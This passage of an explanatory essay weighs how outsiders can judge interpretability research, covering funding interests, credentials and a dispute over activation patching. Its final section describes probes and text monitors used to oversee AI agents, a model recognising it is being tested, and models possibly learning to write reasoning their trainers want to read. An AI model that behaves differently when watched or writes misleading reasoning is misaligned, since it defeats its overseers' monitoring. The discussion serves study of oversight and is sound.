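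The detectors of 2026 are a long way from Amodei's goal, because each looks for a kind of problem that researchers had defined in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the general methods that networks learn. They call it a conjecture that people can, and nobody has shown that it is true. The network that adds numbers on a circle supports the conjecture, but that network is tiny. The large models that subtract by combining many small rules are less encouraging, because people can understand each rule but can't keep track of them all.

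### What do they stand to gain?

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap might be innocent, because companies may fund research mainly on drugs that already look promising. But a reader who knows only who funded each report still has a reason to be more careful with the company-funded ones.

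AI developers have a similar interest in appearing to understand the models they sell. They also employ many of the leading interpretability researchers, who often study their employers' closed models. When Anthropic reports what it found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders can question the reasoning but can't repeat the experiment on the same model. By contrast, anyone can download the Pythia models that Heap and colleagues studied and repeat their work. Hollinsworth and colleagues have also released their training data, so other researchers can check it for flaws.

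Developers have published bad results about their own methods as well as good ones. Google DeepMind's team reported that its favoured tool performed worse than a simpler one, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that circuit tracing often fails to give a satisfying picture. Critics have interests too, since a surprising negative result can make a researcher's reputation. Nanda also had a reason to defend his team's decision to move away from sparse autoencoders. An outsider therefore can't settle much by asking who benefits, but can reasonably give extra weight to findings that other people can check.

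Goldman also warns of biases that affect a whole field. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all get into the habit of overstating their evidence, especially to outsiders. Agreement among colleagues then doesn't protect outsiders from overstated claims, because the colleagues share the habit. A mild example is the looser wording Anthropic used when it told general readers how Claude adds numbers.

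### Credentials and arguments

Outsiders can learn little from an interpretability researcher's credentials. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts those experts regard as fundamental. Williams and colleagues note that people often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", which means roughly that its researchers have yet to agree on the fundamentals. A doctorate in machine learning is relevant because it shows that someone can train and test networks, but it doesn't show that their account of what a network is doing is right.

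Arguments are more useful, even to someone who can't follow all of them. Goldman suggests watching whether each side answers the other's objections. If one expert always has a reply and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing much.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that shows what an outsider can learn this way. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that when researchers test an explanation by changing a network's activations, the change might have the expected effect by activating a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. The explanation would then misrepresent how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues, who had developed one of the methods in question, replied in part that their explanations still let people predict and control the model.

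Both sides may be right. An engineer could learn to start a car every time by connecting two wires under the dashboard, without learning how the ignition key works. Similarly, this reply defends the method's usefulness but leaves open whether it describes the mechanism correctly, and an outsider can notice this without understanding the mathematics. The reply should reassure her if she wants a way to control a model, but if she wants to know why the model does what it does, she still has reason to ask.

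### How developers use internal evidence

Developers mostly treat evidence from a model's internals as a supplement to behavioural evidence. For example, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, it still got its evidence of bad behaviour from watching what the model did.

According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, the leading methods for monitoring AI agents read text, including the agents' actions and written reasoning. Some commercial systems now use probes as well. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. A company can therefore run one on every response and send the flagged responses to a person or to a slower monitor that uses more compute. This suits a tool whose alarms are usually false, provided that nobody treats the probe's flag as conclusive.

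If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may have more reason to rely on probes, even if the probes become no more accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on a model's reasoning during training, which could teach it to write what its trainers want to read. They also note that models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning.
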